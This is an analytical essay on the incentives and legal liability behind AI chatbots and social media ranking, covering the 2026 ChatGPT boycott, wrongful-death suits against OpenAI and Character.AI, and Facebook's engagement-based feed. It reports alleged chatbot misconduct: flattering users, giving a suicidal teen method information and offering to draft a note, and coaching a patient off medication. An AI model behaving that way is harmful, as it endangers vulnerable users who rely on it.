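The amounts may be too small for that. A hypothetical airline's chatbot might answer a million questions a year and save $2 on each, or $2 million in all. If it misleads one customer in 10,000 and each of them loses $800, customers lose $80,000 in total. If one in ten of those customers claims successfully, the airline pays $8,000 and customers bear the other $72,000. Even if the airline had to compensate all of them, it would keep the chatbot, and on these figures it would be right to. But it would have much more reason to demand a better one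 if it had to pay $80,000 instead of $8,000.

An airline can also reduce its losses without improving the model, by stopping the chatbot from discussing refunds and sending passengers to the official policy page. That protects its own passengers but not the customers of other companies that use the same model.

### The ChatGPT cancellations of 2026

The largest customer protest in these years was mainly about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, not how a chatbot behaved. On Friday, February 27, 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The contract was worth $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. The Defense Department had accepted limits similar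 to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many users thought OpenAI was taking advantage of Anthropic's refusal.

The most widely repeated statistic, a 295% increase in ChatGPT uninstalls, comes from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026) explained in its report *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that Americans deleted the app almost four times as often on Saturday, February 28, as they had on Friday. BGR later reported 295% as the increase for the whole of March. Over the first four days, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous month. Sensor Tower published no absolute number, so the percentage doesn't show how many people left.

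One firm estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, roughly doubling in two days. Singh (2026) reported in *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 295% after Pentagon deal; Claude tops US charts* that Appfigures, a competing firm, estimated Saturday's rise at 88%. The gap between the two estimates shows how imprecise such figures are. Friday's increase came largely before OpenAI finalized its deal that night, so those people were responding to Anthropic's refusal, or to the publicity around it, and not to anything OpenAI had done.

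ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on Saturday. Use normally dips on Saturdays because many people use chatbots for work, and Lee found daily use only 2% below the week before. ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. QuitGPT, which organized the boycott, claimed a total of 2.5 million, but reports differ on what it was counting. *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* (Alberto, 2026) called them signatures, while SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* called them engagements, which need not involve leaving ChatGPT.

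Alberto calculated that an even larger boycott would cost OpenAI $10 million a month if ten million people left and 5% of them had been paying $20 a month. That is $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue the company was aiming for in 2026.

How long the shift lasted depends on what one measures. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on February 28, but ChatGPT was back on top by March 9, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). Claude's gains in daily use lasted much longer. Apptopia's briefs give these shares of US daily users among seven leading chatbot apps:

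| 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | 25.2% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | 25% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

Claude's share reached 16.6% in July and slipped to 14.4% in August, Apptopia reported in its September brief. By then Claude's monthly downloads were 57% below their March peak. Uninstalls of ChatGPT were up 413% in March and 132% in April from the same months of 2025, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by Futurism. ChatGPT had many more users than a year earlier, so part of that increase would have happened anyway.

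The boycott doesn't explain all of Claude's growth or all of ChatGPT's decline. According to Apptopia's March brief, ChatGPT's share of US daily users had already fallen from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, mostly to Gemini's benefit. Anthropic had advertised Claude during the Super Bowl that month and had recently made it easier for new users to import another chatbot's memory of them. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the Saturday that uninstalls jumped, and SlashGear read the jump as a sign of opposition to the war. The attack could have made a military contract look worse to people who would otherwise have ignored it, and daily figures can't separate the effect of the contract from that of the attack.

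Many of Claude's new users kept using ChatGPT. In May, 65.8% of the people using Claude's app in the US also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3% in January, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile customers. It qualified this a little in its July brief, reporting that ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT over the next 30 days. Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users in June.

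Subscriptions are better evidence of lost revenue than downloads. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used emailed receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Of the people who had paid for both, a quarter had kept only Claude and 5% only ChatGPT. But they had chosen Claude before the Pentagon dispute began and may have preferred it for their work, so the figures don't show why anyone cancelled.

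OpenAI did respond to the protest, in three days, about as long as it took to start withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o. On Monday, March 2, Altman admitted that the agreement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and said OpenAI was revising it. The new terms were to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and keep intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services.

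Customers had objected to a publicly reported decision by OpenAI's managers. ChatGPT gave the same answers on Saturday as on Friday, and none of the promised changes affected how the model behaved. Customers also could not check the promises they had won. Whether the Pentagon keeps to its limits inside a classified network is a credence quality, which buyers cannot verify even after purchase, so subscribers who returned in March had to trust OpenAI.

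## Chatbot harm to vulnerable users, and the lawsuits that followed

Customers who deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract had read about the contract in the news and could leave whenever they liked. A user who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide may not notice that a chatbot is making him worse, and may depend on it more as he declines. If he dies, the company loses one customer and may never learn why. The same chatbot still helps nearly everyone else with everyday tasks such as homework and recipes.

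### What the averages miss

A developer that relies on average ratings and return visits could easily overlook such a harm. Suppose it gives a new model to 10,000 users, leaves another 10,000 with the old one, and finds that 80% of the second group come back the next week. If 15 people in the first group are at risk of suicide, and the new model upsets them so badly that none return, that group's return rate falls by 0.12 percentage points. Chance alone would often make two groups of this size differ by half a point. If the 15 also lower their ratings from 4.5 stars to one, the average rating falls by about 0.005 stars.

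Vulnerable users may also come back more often, which counts as success by the usual measures of a product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed for his parents, alleges that by March he was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, that he came to exchange more than 650 messages a day with it, and that he subscribed to the paid version.

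OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on October 27, estimates how many users show signs of distress. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week, at 800 million users |
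|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million. The estimates are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been in distress without ChatGPT, and it may have helped some of them.

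OpenAI also warned that small differences in how it measures such rare signs could change the figures considerably. For example, if 500 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 400 of them and wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 other users will flag about 700 people, or 0.07%. About 300 of those flags will be wrong, and the detector will miss 100 people who do show signs. If it wrongly flagged only 1 in 10,000, the estimate would fall to 0.05% without any change in users' conditions. But even if the true figure for suicidal planning were a tenth of the estimate, it would still mean 120,000 people a week.

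### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI, made by the start-up Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old user from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into sexualized conversations and prompted him to kill himself, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. Her lawyers have called it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States.

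Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Both men had worked at Google before they started the company, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). A start-up may be unable to pay large damages, but Google can, so including it in the suit reduced the judgment-proof problem.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces the company's first argument, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech bars such claims against media and technology companies. In May, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects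 in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

That ruling gave Garcia the chance to prove her claims, but no jury heard them. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, a court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that she had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other suits. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active in a February entry, before the 90 days had run out.

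Miller (2026) pointed out in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* that social media companies facing similar claims chose to fight in court. Character.AI and Google settled instead, avoiding a verdict that could have guided other families' suits. Other developers learned that such a claim could survive a motion to dismiss, but not what losing at trial would cost.

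### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the complaint, he was telling it about his distress by late fall, and from January 2025 it gave him information about suicide methods. His parents allege that it discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to help him write a suicide note. He died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that it soon withdrew because it flattered users.

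His parents found the conversations only because they searched his devices after his death. The complaint says that otherwise nobody would have known of ChatGPT's part in it. The harm was severe and immediate, but tracing it to a product depended on his family reading months of messages.

OpenAI's systems allegedly detected signs of self-harm risk much earlier. Edelson PC counts 377 messages that they flagged for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Yet the complaint alleges that the systems never ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. The detector was also unreliable. According to the complaint, it gave Adam's final photograph, which showed his preparations, a self-harm risk of 0%.

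The Raines partly blame competition. They allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to May 13, 2024, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If so, competition weakened the checks that might have caught the fault before release.

In its answer, filed on November 25, 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Carrier Management's (2025) summary of the filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product and noted that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

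Both sides' counts could be correct. A chatbot can recommend a helpline and then answer the next question about methods, which is roughly the pattern the Raines allege. The referrals support OpenAI's claim that it had safeguards, but they also suggest that ChatGPT could detect the danger and still continued the conversation.

In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 other suits and paused all of them until the court system assigned a new judge. OpenAI supported the combination and the Raines opposed it, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Combining cases spares courts from deciding the same questions repeatedly, but it delayed a suit that was months ahead of most of the others. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers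 at a July hearing expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. By October 2026 no jury had heard the Raines' case.

| | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | April 11, 2025 |
| Lawsuit and wide publicity | October 2024, about 8 months later | August 26, 2025, 137 days later |
| Main changes to the product | November 2025: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | September and October 2025: parental controls, then a safer version of GPT-5 |
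| Legal outcome | Settlement, January 2026 | Undecided in October 2026 |

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability, which applies even to careful companies, normally covers products, not services or ideas, so developers have good reason to argue that a chatbot is not a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argued this in October 2026, in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. If courts agree, families can still sue for negligence, as the Raines also have, but they must prove the company was careless.

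Nobody has settled what proper care means for a chatbot. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking her medicine and that she died as a result. They propose to use OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models, as evidence. Users cannot override its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has less authority. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for medical advice, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If that argument succeeds, companies may become more careful about medical advice, or about which rules they put in writing.

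### Whether its answers are protected speech

If courts treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech, a family may lose even if it proves that the answers caused harm. Plaintiffs therefore object more to the product's design than to particular answers. The suits against OpenAI challenge ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner and its tendency to prolong conversations. A California judge accepted a similar distinction between design and content when she upheld a verdict against two social media companies in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

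The distinction between design and content is harder to apply to a chatbot. A court can discuss endless scrolling without discussing any particular video, but to discuss a chatbot's flattery, it has to consider what the chatbot wrote. A failure to end a dangerous conversation is easier to describe as a design fault, because the complaint is that the chatbot kept responding at all.

Developers may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. The law fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model writes the answers. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* suggested that whether it protects chatbot developers may be the most consequential question in internet law.

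### How a family shows what caused a death

Causation may be the hardest question. In California, a plaintiff generally has to show that the product was a substantial factor in the harm, though not necessarily the only one. OpenAI can point to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts. His parents can reply that a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be suicidal.

If courts relied on statistics alone, many deaths could go uncompensated. Suppose that 100 people in some group would die by suicide in a year, and that a chatbot raises the number to 150. The chatbot has caused a third of the deaths, but each family's relative would more likely than not have died anyway. If each family had to prove that the chatbot more likely than not caused the death, and had only these figures, a court would award nothing for any of the 50 extra deaths. Families can use chat logs to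 show what a particular person asked, what the model answered and what he did next. Few injured customers have such a detailed record of how they used a product, though someone still has to find it.

### Who can sue, and for how much

Some later suits come from people who never used the chatbot. *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) describes a woman's allegation that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. A state case is about her death and a federal case is about his. In April 2026 a judge refused to halt the federal case, according to *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026). If such claims succeed, developers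 will have to pay for some externalities.

The state of Florida has sued, and its Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Damages against a company fall mainly on its shareholders, but personal liability would fall on the person who decides when to launch a product.

The lawsuits may matter less to OpenAI financially than their number suggests. Suppose each of 50 suits cost the company $10 million, for a total of $500 million. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion when it answered the Raines' suit, so the total would be a thousandth of that value. If a safer model drove away 2% of OpenAI's customers and revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose $600 million a year, based on its 2026 revenue target of $30 billion. Under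 these made-up assumptions, paying the families would be cheaper than preventing the harm. Prevention could easily be cheaper if juries added punitive damages, or if 50 new suits arrived every few months.

### What made the companies act

Little evidence suggests that lost customers prompted the safeguards. OpenAI's managers worried in October 2025 that the safer model was failing to connect with users, which would have been a reason to weaken the safeguards. Character.AI deliberately turned away customers by setting an age limit.

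Bad publicity and litigation fit the timing of OpenAI's changes much better. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). A week later it announced measures for teenagers and people in crisis, and it released parental controls at the end of September. The Wall Street Journal had reported the Soelberg killing the same week the Raines sued, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

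OpenAI said it was already working on recognizing distress. That is plausible, since a company can't develop such safeguards in a week, and GPT-5, released earlier in August, was more resistant to delusions. The lawsuit probably had more effect on when OpenAI announced its plans and how urgently it carried them out than on whether it had any.

Character.AI took longer to act, adding milder safeguards after Garcia sued but letting minors keep talking freely to its chatbots for another year. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into Character.AI, OpenAI and other chatbot companies that September. Garcia's suit was still pending, so Character.AI faced pressure from litigation, publicity and regulators at the same time, and the timing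 doesn't show how much each mattered.

Neither company had lost a trial when it made these changes. The lawsuits seem to have worked largely by publicizing the deaths and making future damages plausible. This is much faster than waiting for a verdict, but the complaint still came 137 days after Adam's death, whereas OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering model in about four days.

### Whether the answers improved

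OpenAI's October 2025 report contains the most detailed evidence that its changes worked. The report counts any answer that does not fully comply with the company's rules for such conversations as bad, even if the answer is merely imperfect.

| Conversations about | Fall in bad answers in real use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Good answers on a hard automated test, August's GPT-5 and the new version | Fall in bad answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
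|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The automated tests probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 20% of cases, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only the cases the first model failed, the first scores zero and the second scores 80%. Some of the jump from 27% to 92% could come from choosing cases this way.

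The clinicians' ratings are more persuasive, though OpenAI recruited the clinicians, who agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, which the Raines blame, and found a smaller but substantial improvement. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, where earlier versions had a known weakness.

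OpenAI did not say how common bad answers had been, so the percentage fall does not show how many remain. If 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had received a bad answer each week, a 65% reduction would still leave 4,200 a week. None of these measures shows whether fewer people died or went to the hospital.

The improvements also did not protect everyone at once. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back for paying customers after they protested its replacement. Wan, the engineer with epilepsy, was allegedly still using it when she died on February 12, 2026, one day before OpenAI removed it from the app. OpenAI had said in October that it was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. If her family's account is accurate, this redirection did not prevent the medical advice they blame for her death.

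Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide that April, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that it never alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). Even if every allegation is true, one death can't show whether such failures became rarer. To find out, an independent researcher would need a random sample of conversations from before and after the changes, which only OpenAI could supply.

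## Recommender systems that profited from harmful engagement

Social media is an older example of a product that can harm the people who keep coming back to it, and outsiders know more about it than about chatbots. Researchers have altered thousands of people's feeds to see what changes, and leaked documents show how Facebook's managers reacted when their staff reported problems.

### How a recommender ranks posts

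A recommender is a program that chooses which posts or videos to show each user, and in what order. It uses the past behavior of that user and others to predict how likely the user is to click or comment on each item, and how long they will watch it. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results to get a score for each item, and puts the highest-scoring item first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

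Suppose a system gives one point for a click, ten for a comment and half a point for each minute of viewing, and has to order two posts:

| | Political insult | Guide to fixing a tap |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of a comment | 8% | 2% |
| Expected viewing time | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Score | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Viewers who later wish they had not seen it | 70% | 5% |

The insult ranks first because the score doesn't include regret. If the system also subtracted twice the chance of regret, the guide would rank first, with a score of 1.0 to the insult's 0.7. But companies rarely learn what users regret, because few users answer surveys or press a "do not recommend" button. Ranking the guide first would also reduce comments and viewing time.

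### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that its News Feed would favor interactions between friends and family over articles and videos from publishers. He cited research showing that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook also had a commercial motive for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. One employee made the commercial case in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

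Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) in points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points by factors that depended on how the people were connected. Before those multipliers, an argument with ten significant comments counted as much as 300 likes.

In tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but two measures that mattered to the business got better. The fall in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Yet when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

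Publishers and political parties said the new formula pushed them toward worse content. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform." One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the parties may have wanted to blame an algorithm, but Facebook's own researchers also concluded that the weight on reshares amplified angry voices. They also found some benefits, since users considered posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

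In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares," posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others later focused on the algorithm's boost for posts it predicted people would share or comment on further down the chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that weakening this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

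Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In 2021, Facebook began putting less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts, after criticism of how protesters had used the site before the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. BNN Bloomberg reported that other proposals from the company's integrity staff, who worked on harmful content, also met resistance, and that managers sometimes overruled them.

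Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told Hagey and Horwitz that any algorithm risks promoting objectionable material, and that the integrity team existed to reduce it. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions, which had been growing since long before Facebook. Stone's point is a good reply to anyone who blames Facebook for polarization as a whole, but the staff claimed only that one feature made the site angrier than it had to be.

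Bad publicity may also have lost some of its effect. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), Eli Pariser, who had discussed polarization with Facebook officials, described sincere soul-searching at the company after 2016. He thought it began to fade after March 2018, when Facebook was in trouble because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained users' data. He said people inside the company came to feel that the media would hate them regardless. Managers who believe that have less reason to make changes to protect the company's reputation.

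### Whether people value what they use

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the user's political opponents.

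Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the others (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. Time on Twitter was therefore a weak guide to what users wanted in general, and a misleading one for political tweets.

When researchers ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. The ranking may have dropped opponents' tweets partly because it had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from. A platform with millions could look for civil tweets from the other side.

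Researchers can also compare use with satisfaction by removing posts that people say they dislike. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group of them, the extension spent six weeks hiding posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that software rated as toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen. The group spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there. They also spent 22% more time on other sites, especially social media such as Reddit, so a platform that removed toxic content when its competitors didn't would lose some of its users' time to them.

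The drop in use doesn't show that these people missed the toxic posts, because a user may dislike an insult and still be unable to resist the argument below it. In a separate experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although doing so earned them nothing. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a neutral one, but profanity made no clear difference. The researchers called the evidence on welfare mixed, and the abstract of their May 2026 revision no longer mentions it.

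Kalra (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. Replacing the ranked feed with random posts reduced users' exposure to toxic posts by 27% and their use of the platform by 35%. A random feed also loses the benefits of ranking, so use would fall by less than 35% if the platform removed only the toxic posts. Still, the drop shows why no platform would voluntarily stop ranking posts.

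People may also use a product more than they think they should. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment on this with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers temporarily paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and these participants cut it by 56 minutes a day. They continued to use it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. Letting participants set limits on their own future screen time also reduced use substantially. People who already used social media only as much as they wanted would have had no reason to set a limit.

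The researchers used these results and an economic model to estimate that addiction accounts for about one-third of social media use, according to a summary by Brookings, a Washington think tank. For someone who spends 90 minutes a day on these apps, that would be about 30 minutes they would rather spend on something else. The estimate depends on the model, and people may well value the other two-thirds of their use.

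Even users with perfect self-control may be unhappy with a product they won't give up. Suppose a student would have to be paid $50 to leave Instagram for a month while her friends stayed, but would pay $20 for everyone on campus, including her, to lose it. Compared with a campus without Instagram, she is $20 worse off if everyone uses it and $70 worse off if only she leaves. She therefore stays, and an economist who looks only at the $50 will wrongly conclude that Instagram benefits her.

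In experiments with real money at stake, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that TikTok and Instagram made students better off by the standard measure, but worse off once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*). Brookings (2026) reports that the experiments included more than 1,000 US college students, and that those who used the apps were willing to pay for a four-week shutdown on their campus. Their most common reason for using something they wished did not exist was fear of missing out, which may be stronger on a campus than among older people with more scattered friends.

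### How large the harm is

None of these experiments shows that social media does most of its users serious harm, and the measured effects on mental health are small. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier experiments in which people left Facebook before an American election. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations in 2018, and an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by about 0.06 in 2020. Effects on political hatred are uncertain. A 2023 study that Milli and colleagues cite altered the Facebook and Instagram algorithms and found no significant change in how users felt about the other political side weeks or months later.

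Hiding toxic posts made users' mental health worse in the 2026 study, which complicates the usual account of such posts. The study's extension hid them on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks in an experiment with 664 people. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of other posts at random had no such effect. People who stopped seeing the toxic posts also became lonelier, perhaps because some of those posts came from friends or political allies, and without the posts users knew less about what people around them were debating.

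So Facebook might have made some users' lives worse if it had hidden every angry post. The study is less reassuring about ranking, because the platforms' algorithms kept choosing what to promote in all the groups. It also measured only the effects on readers, and it cites strong evidence that hateful posts contribute to violence against minorities. A small average effect can also hide severe harm to a few people. Narayanan and Kapoor had this kind of dispute in mind when they contrasted social media with self-driving cars, whose crashes are much harder to dispute.

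### Why users and advertisers did not punish it

A Facebook user who objected to his feed could leave only by giving up contact with people who stayed. Economists call this a network effect, in which each person's use makes the product more valuable to others or makes going without it worse for them. If he decided to use Facebook less instead, he had to keep to that decision every evening, which many participants in Allcott's experiment evidently found hard.

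Some of the harm fell on people who were not users. If Polish politics became nastier, Poles who had never opened Facebook had to live with the results too, and they could not respond by closing an account.

Facebook's paying customers were its advertisers, not its users. In July 2020 more than a thousand companies paused their advertising on Facebook in a boycott called Stop Hate for Profit. The boycott did not stop Facebook's annual revenue from growing that year, to $86 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. Most of the company's millions of smaller advertisers did not take part. The pandemic was also moving shopping online, so annual revenue can't show exactly how much the boycott cost Facebook.

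Twitter suffered more after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 and many advertisers worried about appearing beside offensive posts. The average price of a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024, according to figures collected by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues. They also cite evidence that advertisers often don't know what their ads appear next to. Even advertisers who care about the content can't withdraw their money over it until they find out.

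### The verdicts of 2026

Courts began to impose large costs only in 2026, eight years after the News Feed change. Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, faced the largest.

| Case | Subject | Outcome by early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K.G.M., Los Angeles | A young woman's addiction to social media as a child | In March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million; both companies have appealed |
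| New Mexico's first case | Misleading statements about young users' safety | $375 million in penalties, then $567 million for a teen mental health fund, with changes for teenage users |
| Most other states | Harm to teenagers | Settlement with Meta in August, worth up to $18 billion, with changes to Instagram and Facebook |
| New Mexico's second case | Misleading statements about privacy and hate speech | $25 billion penalty in October; Meta says it will appeal |

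The Los Angeles case was the first of several meant to guide the outcome of thousands of similar suits. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube appealed in July, a few days after Meta. No other Los Angeles jury has decided such a claim. The next two plaintiffs chosen for trial either settled or dropped their claims. Meta settled with another two in October, and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, settled with both on November 2, two days before opening statements were due. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) noted that settling also kept executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view.

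The first verdict, for $6 million, equaled about 37 minutes of Facebook's 2020 revenue, so it mattered mainly for what it implied about the other suits. The $18 billion settlement with the states, by contrast, equals about a fifth of that year's revenue. Meta made $5 billion of it conditional on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). That gives the states a reason to pursue Meta's rivals, which might otherwise attract the teenagers whose use Meta agreed to restrict.

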